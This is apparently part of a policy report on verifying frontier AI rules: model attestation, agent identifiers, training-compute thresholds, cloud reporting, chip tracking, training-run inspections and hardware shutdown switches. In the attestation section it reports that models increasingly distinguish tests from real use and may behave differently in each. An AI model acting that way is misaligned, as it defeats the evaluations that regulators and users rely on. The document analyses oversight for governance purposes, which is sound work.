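Cost used to be a serious obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because the sealed environments they used did not support AI chips. Producing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the seal and $0.12 on an AI chip. Newer AI chips can run in a sealed mode themselves. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% when serving models on a well-configured machine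 with up to eight chips. Poor configuration raised this to 30% or 40%, and training was 10% to 13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in low figures. They did not test whether the seal was secure, and they did not measure frontier training, which uses many thousands of chips across many machines.

Even a perfect attestation proves only that the model customers are using is the one the auditor tested. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that attestation establishes which code is running, not whether that code is harmless. If the auditor's test was too easy, an unsafe model could pass it and still receive a valid attestation. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so the same weights may behave differently in each.

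Even slight retraining completely changes a model's hash, though it may have no effect on safety. Removing a filter that blocks dangerous answers does not change the hash, so the signed statement would also have to cover the filters and other settings. Regulators would have to decide which changes require a new test.

Customers must also trust whoever makes the hardware, and researchers have found flaws in several sealed environments. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that attestation does not protect against a company that controls the whole attestation system. Google designs many of its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centres, so in the Deep Think case it could have been vouching for itself. Attestation would work better for a developer that rents another company's machines. The hardware is commercially available and some companies use it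 to protect private data, but none of the three state laws requires a frontier developer to attest to the model it serves.

### Tracing an agent to a responsible party

Hugging Face discovered the July attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and co-authors had proposed identifiers for agents in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) and *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). An identifier would show a website or business that it was dealing with an AI agent, and could link to information such as who had deployed the agent and whether it had caused earlier incidents. Chan and colleagues later described tying an agent to a legal identity, so that a particular person or company could be held responsible for the agent's actions.

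Suppose the veterinary practice's agent orders 500 boxes of a sedative instead of 5. The agent sends its order with an identifier signed by the software company that supplied the agent and a permission signed by the practice. The wholesaler checks both signatures and can see that the agent acts for a real customer and that the practice allowed it to order up to 20 boxes at a time, so the wholesaler should refuse the order. If it ships the boxes anyway, everybody can establish which agent placed the order, for whom, and with what authority, but a court would still have to decide who was careless.

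The permission needs to come from a system that the agent does not control. Zhao gives the example of an agent that records a user's click on "confirm" in its own chat window. The record shows that the window registered a click under the user's account, but not that the user authorised that particular email to that particular address. A separate server that issues permissions can record both, though it cannot show what the user understood.

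Standards for agent identifiers are mostly still drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a working draft on agent identity in September 2026, but it creates no legal duty. The signatures are easy to produce, so the main difficulty is getting thousands of businesses to issue and check them.

Identifiers would help least in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that is breaking into a server is unlikely to present a valid identifier, and so is an open-weight model run by a criminal. If websites refused all traffic without an identifier, ordinary visitors might have to prove that they are human, and perhaps who they are. A sensible compromise is to require identifiers for agents that spend money, sign contracts or handle sensitive records. Only the issuer would be allowed to link an identifier to a named customer,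 and the law would define when it must do so.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Regulators use training compute to decide which developers to regulate. The usual estimate for a model's initial training is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more, for a total of six. Training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. That is 12 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 20% above California's threshold of 10^26.

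The formula needs adjusting for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models in Asad and Grunseid's tests, has about 229 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion for each token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of 38. If the model in the example used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is still above the EU's threshold but far below California's.

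The formula also leaves out later training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose a model with 10^12 parameters has an initial training run on 10^13 tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 operations. It then writes and learns from 6 × 10^12 tokens of its own, which adds 4.8 × 10^25 and brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26, just above California's threshold. If the developer left out the operations spent on writing, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold. California's law counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning, so the developer should include the operations for both writing and learning.

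Training compute does not include the computing power a model uses when it answers a question. Bengio and colleagues report that recent improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more computing power while they work. A model below a training-compute threshold could therefore become more dangerous without any further training. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want governments to be able to change the measure as well as the number. Training compute is at least an easy way to decide which companies should answer questions about safety.

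### What a cloud company can report

Outsiders can check a developer's estimate of its training compute by counting chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 1.2 × 10^26 operations would occupy about 39,000 chips for 90 days. A company that rents out that many chips knows who the customer is, how many chips it uses and for how long, but usually not whether the customer is training a model or serving one, let alone whether it is following its safety framework.

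In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers that trained very large models. The department proposed rules but never completed them, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round export controls by using chips remotely in another country (BIS 2026).

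The rule covers data centres that give companies based in China, Macau and about 20 other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100 chips. Anyone who knowingly supplies chips for such a data centre needs a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), "knowingly" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead.

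This limit is strict by the standards of frontier training. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. But the checks concern who owns the customer, so an American developer that broke its safety framework would pass them easily.

A safety regulator could use the same approach by requiring cloud companies to report any customer that rents enough chips for a frontier training run. The regulator could then compare those reports with the models developers had declared. This would be fairly cheap, because cloud companies already measure usage to bill their customers. The reporting duty would also have to cover developers that own their data centres, since the cloud companies' reports would miss them.

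### Finding out where chips are

Smuggled chips do not appear in cloud companies' reports. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes the best-known technical response, which measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network also causes delays. The chip has to sign its answer with its own key to show which chip was located.

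The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory for exported chips. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted. Timed signals and periodic inspections are two options. Rehman criticises periodic inspections because they are of little use if smugglers can predict them.

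Companies publicly disagree about whether the Act is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet them, but put nothing in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that timed signals were also the cheapest option.

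Nvidia itself has since weakened the association's argument. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November the company announced that smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool reads data from the servers without changing anything, and that newer chips can also attest that they are genuine. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not announced a deadline or, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, any penalty for refusing. The number of chips covered does not show how much smuggling the tool prevents.

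By 4 December the Chip Security Act had cleared its last committee obstacle. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to pass the defence bill for the act to become law.

The Act is about exports, so it would not directly enforce a safety framework. It could still help a safety regulator later, because inspectors need a reliable list of chips before they can check training runs.

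### Checking a training run

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how such inspections could work. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved at various stages. An inspector would choose some chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to show which declared run each one came from. The inspector would then repeat short stretches of that run and check that they produced the expected weights.

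If a country has a million AI chips and a developer secretly uses 39,000 of them for a frontier run, a random sample of only 76 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from the secret run. Checking a declared run by repeating part of it takes more computing power. Repeating 1% of a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 390 chips for 90 days.

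If this kind of check worked, it would prove that a training run used roughly the declared data, method and amount of computing power. A regulator could then use it to enforce a compute limit or find a model that a company had failed to report. It would not prove that the finished model was safe, and it would depend on the list of chips being complete. AI chips do not always give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to allow some differences without letting a dishonest developer hide anything important.

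Nobody has publicly shown the whole scheme working on a frontier run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* applies a similar idea to fine-tuning by having an outsider spot-check parts of the work instead of repeating all of it. This problem is more manageable, and solving it is useful because a hospital that pays for a model fine-tuned on its own data has no other good way to know whether the supplier did the work as agreed.

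### Tools that could stop a run

All the tools described so far leave the decision to a person. A regulator who learns that a developer is serving an untested model still has to use a legal power to block it, and the developer or its cloud provider then has to comply by cutting off access.

Some proposals would build enforcement into the hardware. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it connects. In 2025 he proposed that chips without the proper export licence should not start up. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* called this much harder to build than a location check. The Chip Security Act contains no such requirement.

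*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a series of papers by James Petrie and colleagues, proposes a more general design. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. It would check the chip's work against a set of rules and could block work that broke them. Governments could update the rules, for example to require a safety test before any run above a certain size. The design is still at the research stage, and even a finished version would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

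The most obvious objection to any built-in off switch is that someone who stole its key could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI laboratories. Nvidia made this argument in August 2025, after Chinese officials questioned it about possible hidden controls in its chips. Supporters reply that a published design, which outsiders can examine, is safer than a secret one, and that several organisations could each hold part of the key. These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it, and a single flaw could affect every chip of the same design.

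False stops would be common even with very reliable chips. If each chip wrongly stopped once in a million days, a run on 39,000 chips would have a false stop about every 26 days. Designers could require many chips to agree before a shutdown, and could give the operator a warning and time to respond. With these safeguards, automatic shutdown would work for a training run, but it would be riskier for a model that hospitals were using, because a mistaken shutdown might hurt more people than a short delay in stopping a real problem.

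The privacy objection is easier to answer for some rules than for others. A processor can check that a run stays below a compute limit and report only yes or no, without revealing the data or the model. To enforce a rule against training a model to hack, the processor would have to examine what the model was learning, which businesses and governments would be much less willing to accept.

The hardest objection to answer is concentration of power, because whoever writes the rules for the chips could decide which companies and countries may use advanced AI. Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world would accept that risk if the United States controlled the rules, and the American government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives American companies a reason to worry too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several countries could control the rules jointly, so that none could change them alone.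 Most countries would still have no say, however, so joint control would not protect them.

Within one country, a hardware switch adds fairly little to legal orders. Frontier models run in a limited number of large data centres whose operators the government can identify, and an operator can challenge an order in court before or soon after it takes effect. A chip that shut itself off would enforce the rule before anyone had heard the company's side. The case for a switch is stronger between rival governments, because neither can enforce a court order against the other's data centres.
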